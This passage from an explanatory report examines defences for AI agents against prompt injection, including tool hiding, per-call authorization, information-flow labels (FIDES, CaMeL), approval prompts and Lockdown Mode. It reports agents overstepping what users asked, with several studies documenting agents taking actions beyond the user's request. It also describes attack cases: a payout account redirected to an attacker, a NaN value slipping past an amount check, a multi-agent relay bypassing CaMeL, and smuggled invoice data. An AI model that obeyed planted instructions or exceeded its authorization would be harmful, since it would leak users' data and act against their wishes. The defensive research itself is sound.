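The agent application can also hide a tool until the task requires it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that shows the model a risky tool only if the next step needs it and a trusted source has confirmed a relevant fact, such as the recipient of an email. If the assistant only has to summarise an email, the system never shows it the tool for sending one.

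Iyer and Babu first tested this with a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction if it had the necessary tool. Of the 100 tools, 26 could change, send or delete something.

| Tools the agent could see | Successful injections |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request | 100% |
| Those it had enough information to use | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 25% |
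| Those needed for the next step, with risky ones hidden until authorized | 0% |

The agent completed every legitimate task in all five conditions. Iyer and Babu then compared the fourth and fifth conditions using seven commercially hosted models, with 240 attacks on each model in each condition. Every model had a 25% injection rate in the fourth condition and 0% in the fifth, while the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) rose by about 17%.

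The identical results are unsurprising. The risky tool was visible in exactly a quarter of the attacks, and the test forced most models to choose a tool, so the 25% is weak evidence of how easily planted text misleads them. The 0% is more or less guaranteed, because a model can't call a tool that the application doesn't offer and wouldn't run. The test did usefully show that hiding the tools didn't stop the models from completing legitimate tasks that needed them.

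The protection fails if planted text can forge the confirmation, and it ends once the tool becomes visible to the assistant. When Ana asks the assistant to reply to a client, it needs the email-sending tool, and planted text could then make it write to someone else.

Hiding a tool also leaves the permission in place. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* argues for withholding the credential itself, since an agent can't misuse one it doesn't have, however sophisticated its reasoning. Withholding the credential is stronger than hiding the tool, as long as the application doesn't hold it either, since someone could steal it from there.

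### Open-ended tasks and searches

Narrow grants are easiest to set up when the user knows what the task requires. For an open-ended task such as watching for increases in her internet bill, Ana could give the assistant its own mailbox and automatically forward her internet provider's messages there. The assistant would see the bills without seeing her other mail. But it could only watch for problems she had already thought of, and people want proactive agents partly to catch problems they haven't thought of.

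Searching is similarly difficult because an assistant can't find a file it has no access to. If a file's name is probably enough to find it, Google's `drive.metadata.readonly` scope is a good compromise. It lets an application see files' names and other details but not their contents. The assistant could suggest a few files, and Ana could use a file picker to give it access to the right ones. A planted instruction could still make the assistant reveal that a file called `Salaries 2026` exists, but not the salaries in it.

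This doesn't work if Ana wants to find every contract with a particular clause, because the assistant has to search the text of all of them. She could let it read the whole drive for one session, with email and web access turned off and no links or images in its answers. The assistant would then have no obvious way to send the files out, even if it followed instructions planted in one of them.

### Consent fatigue

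Narrower and shorter grants usually mean more approval prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and report that MiniScope showed a permission prompt for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's attitude to risk. With thirty tasks a day, Ana would see 5 to 18 prompts instead of sixty consent screens, which is still a lot for an assistant meant to save her time.

This test used simulated users, so it shows how often people would have to decide but not how well they would do it. Someone who always chooses "Always allow" sees only the first few prompts and soon gives the agent nearly as much access as a broad grant would. According to MCP's guidance, people may also abandon a connection because the consent screen lists too many scopes. Zhu and colleagues could have limited a Slack permission in MiniScope to one channel or person, but they chose fairly coarse permissions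 because they worried that users would stop reading the prompts.

Granting access is much less tiring when it is part of something the user was already going to do. When Ana selects three contracts in a file picker, she tells the assistant what to work on and gives it access at the same time. PAuth has a similar advantage because she has to describe the task anyway. Both require her to be there when the task starts, so neither helps much if an assistant working on its own needs another file while she is away.

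## Checking each action when access stays broad

Narrower grants offer little protection when a task, such as finding every contract with a particular clause, needs the whole drive. Other software can still limit what Ana's assistant does with that access by checking each tool call before the service carries it out, or by blocking the ways data could leave.

### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

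Hiding tools from the model doesn't limit how it uses the ones it can see. If Ana's assistant has a tool for sending email, it can write to anyone. Per-call authorization happens outside the model and checks each tool call with its actual arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment.

Agent software often checks the form of a call. For instance, it may require an account number to be text and an amount to be a number. An attacker's account number would also pass this check, so it doesn't amount to authorization, though the two are easy to confuse.

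*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of a toolkit that lets agents use the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three checks the argument values after the model outputs a call and blocks the call if they aren't allowed. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit which operations the agent may use, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount or customer the model chose.

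Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain has an optional component for human approval. Stripe may also run more checks on its servers, which the audit didn't cover. But a developer who assumes the framework handles authorization ends up with none.

### ScopeGate and the changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy is a program called ScopeGate. In his main example, an agent works for a shop and can change the bank account that receives the shop's income. Planted text misleads the model into calling `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. When he passed this call to LangChain, LangChain ran the tool and changed the account in a simulated payment system.

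ScopeGate puts each call through a series of checks:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list. `update_payout_account` is, so the call passes.
2. Restricted arguments must have permitted values. The only permitted account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
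4. Where the operator requires it, the call must come with a key that prevents the same action from happening twice.

ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and blocks the call if an error occurs. It doesn't use a language model to decide. The list of permitted accounts must also come from a source the agent's model can't influence, since planted text could otherwise make the agent add the attacker's account to the list first.

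ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed test calls, which used tricks such as invisible characters and misspelt tool names. These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling. That check let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because any comparison with NaN comes out false.

Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

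The payments were simulated, there was only one adaptive attacker, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote the fixed tests himself. ScopeGate follows fixed rules, so an attacker needs only one input that the rules handle wrongly, and 77 failed attempts don't prove that none exists. Still, a check like this is particularly useful with cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, when planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the task, the cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the leading models.

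The method suits payouts because a shop has one correct account. Ana could list her clients' addresses as the only permitted recipients, but her assistant could still send `Salaries 2026` to a client who had planted an instruction. To prevent this, she would need a rule for which clients may receive each of her 12,000 files. PAuth avoids such lists by working out the expected calls from the user's request, but the services have to support it.

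### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached when a program copies or combines it. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result takes the strictest label of each kind.

Suppose Ana and a client may both read a contract, but only Ana may read the salary file. The permitted readers of a text based on both are the people on both lists:

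{Ana, client} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}

The system would therefore block an email sending this text to the client, even though his address is on the list of permitted recipients. Ana would still have to label her files, but she could label them by folder or copy the labels from the drive's sharing settings.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses both kinds of label. Once the model has read untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the model does next as untrusted and can block consequential actions, such as sending money. This would soon stop most work, so FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the main model where possible. It stores the text under a name such as `#read_emails_0`, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents.

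If the text has to be read, a second, quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools, so planted text can't make it send or delete anything. For example, the main model might have it check whether an email contains a meeting request and allow only "yes" or "no", which leaves hardly any room for an attacker's instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time, and the main model passes them to the calendar without reading them.

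CaMeL, another 2025 system, settles the plan before any model reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a privileged model, which sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads any text the task requires. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can apply rules to every tool call.

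If Ana asks for a summary of three contracts, the program finds them, reads them and has the quarantined model summarise them. A line hidden in a contract can't add a step that sends an email, because the model that wrote the program never saw the line. At most, the line can influence a choice already in the program, such as what to do if a contract has expired.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but none succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. However, without attacks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. When the researchers added rules to the ordinary agent without hiding untrusted text, it completed 42%, so hiding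 the text recovered some of the loss. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Many of the failures were deliberate. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported testing CaMeL with five models in a setup where several agents divided the work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

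Stronger models lose less from CaMeL, but they also seem to need it less. CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks from 36.1% to 0.5% for the older GPT-4.1, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks in the test, since stronger ones have succeeded against every leading model. The best reason to use CaMeL with a current model is therefore to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

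Competing researchers have reported larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *APPA* (2026) tested rules based on FIDES under difficult conditions, and agents finished 36% to 45% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 69% to 77% for APPA. These results may be unfair to both systems, because the *SecureClaw* researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code and the version of FIDES in the *APPA* figures didn't hide untrusted text. The results still make it hard to accept the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance".

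Better planning can recover some of the lost work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when it plans. It completed more tasks than earlier systems that enforced the same rules without planning around them, and it relied less on human oversight.

### Longer tasks and several agents

Labels are hard to remove once added. After Ana's assistant has read a confidential file, everything it writes may count as confidential, including a harmless note about office hours. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it on thousands of artificial tasks, without a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. When agents had to pass information through other agents, longer tasks led to more unnecessary restrictions. Dividing the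 work among more agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but neither solved the problem.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For example, Ana could read a summary and mark it as suitable for a client, although the protection would then depend on her judgement again.

Dividing work among agents can also create a gap in CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each using CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. This had no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, but the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its request to the messaging agent. The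 messaging agent trusted the whole request and also sent the email.

The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions and having the software enforce the separation. After this change, no attack succeeded in their tests, and the completion rate fell by only another 3.2 percentage points.

### ChatGPT's approval settings

Like Google's servers, ChatGPT can ask the user to approve an action in a connected app. Its settings offer up to four levels, depending on the account and the app:

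| Setting | When ChatGPT asks |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Before some higher-risk actions, though it may refuse others |
| Allow all actions | No additional prompts for supported actions |

OpenAI says actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase may need extra review. The approval prompt shows the app and the proposed action. The user can allow the action once, refuse it or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow". Members of a company's managed workspace can't choose "Always allow" for app actions.

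Ana would probably choose "Allow read actions", because approving every file in a search of the whole drive would be impractical. Planted text could then make the assistant read `Salaries 2026` without asking her, but she would have a chance to stop it from emailing the file.

These settings have become more flexible. When Michael and Roesner (2026) tried ChatGPT in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*, it asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Across five commercial agents, they found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could barely see or control.

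### How carefully people review prompts

Chen and colleagues found that Codex's approval modes rule out almost nothing by themselves, so an approval prompt protects users only if they refuse the right requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But in a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after fifty or more prompts.

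The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the study to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks, even after improvements.

People did better with everyday tasks in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

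Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did less well, blocking only about 40% of excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The study wasn't fully randomized, and the agent overreached without an attacker. Even so, it suggests that people who set their own rules may not review the remaining prompts more carefully.

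A permission prompt may also leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file name looks harmless.

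In a study with 80 volunteers, participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Another group saw the user's original instruction and a statement of what the action would do, linked to the steps behind it, and approved 24.2%. A plain log with the same facts reduced approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the additional information, and the difference between the log and the linked version could be due to chance. Participants took about 33 seconds per decision with the linked version, twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

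These results can replace the earlier assumption that Ana refuses nine theft attempts in ten. If every action that could send data out of her accounts required her approval, her original expected exposure of 520 items would change as follows.

| Refusal rate from | Unsafe requests refused | Ana's expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 449 items |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 286 items |
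| Yan, approval of each action | 59.6% | 210 items |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 75.8% | 126 items |

None of these studies involved people protecting their own accounts, so Ana might do better. But even the best result would leave her exposure at more than twice the earlier estimate of 52 items.

Fewer prompts might help if "Always Allow" covers less. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The paper's system limits "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one set of resources. Participants chose this limited version 3.5 times as often as the unlimited version in an ordinary system. Ana could then permanently allow replies to one client and still get a prompt before the agent replies to anyone else.

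### Lockdown Mode

To steal data, an attacker must also have a way to send it out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, blocks many of the channels an attacker could use, without trying to recognise planted text. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* reports that OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

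According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT can't send data to an attacker's site by opening an address there. It also stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web and turns off agent mode and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. On personal accounts, it blocks live access and changes to connected services where these conflict with its protections.

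For Ana, this would be much like disconnecting her accounts. She could upload three contracts and get a summary, but the assistant couldn't search her drive or answer her email. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* reports that Willison welcomed the setting but pointed out that its existence implies ordinary ChatGPT can't fully prevent a determined attempt to steal data.

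Managed workspaces are more flexible because administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. If Ana's firm had one, she could still search her drive in this mode if an administrator let the assistant read files but not send email or calendar invitations. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow changes that an attacker might be able to see, even in apps they trust.

Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had patched a flaw researchers found in Lockdown Mode.

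### A discount Ana never offered

Suppose a client sends Ana a document with a planted instruction, and she asks her assistant to summarise the document or reply to the client. The table shows how each control would handle four possible instructions, assuming Ana has labelled her files correctly, lets the assistant write only to her clients, and uses Lockdown Mode on a personal account.

| Planted instruction | List of permitted recipients | Information-flow control | Approval prompt | Lockdown Mode |
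|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the salary file to a stranger | Blocks it | Blocks it | Depends on Ana | Blocks it |
| Email the salary file to the client | Allows it | Blocks it | Depends on Ana | Blocks it |
| Offer the client a 30% discount in the reply | Allows it | Usually allows it | Depends on Ana | Blocks all replies |
| Leave a penalty clause out of the summary | Allows it | Allows it | No prompt | Allows it |

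Emailing the client a discount offer is a permitted action with a harmful purpose. Ana asked for a reply, the client is a permitted recipient, and the email contains nothing confidential. With CaMeL, the program would call the quarantined model to draft a reply to the client's document, then send the reply. The planted line couldn't change those steps, but it could change what the quarantined model writes, so the reply could still offer the discount.

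Costa and colleagues call this a text-to-text attack. They point out that a stricter rule could also require the contents of an outgoing message to be trusted. But any reply that draws on the client's document would count as untrusted, so the assistant couldn't send it on its own.

Approval is the only one of these controls that could stop the discount and still let the assistant reply. Ana would have to see the full text, not just the recipient and the subject line, and notice a price she hadn't agreed to. She could realistically do this for a few important emails a day, but if she had to check every reply that carefully, the assistant would save her much less time.
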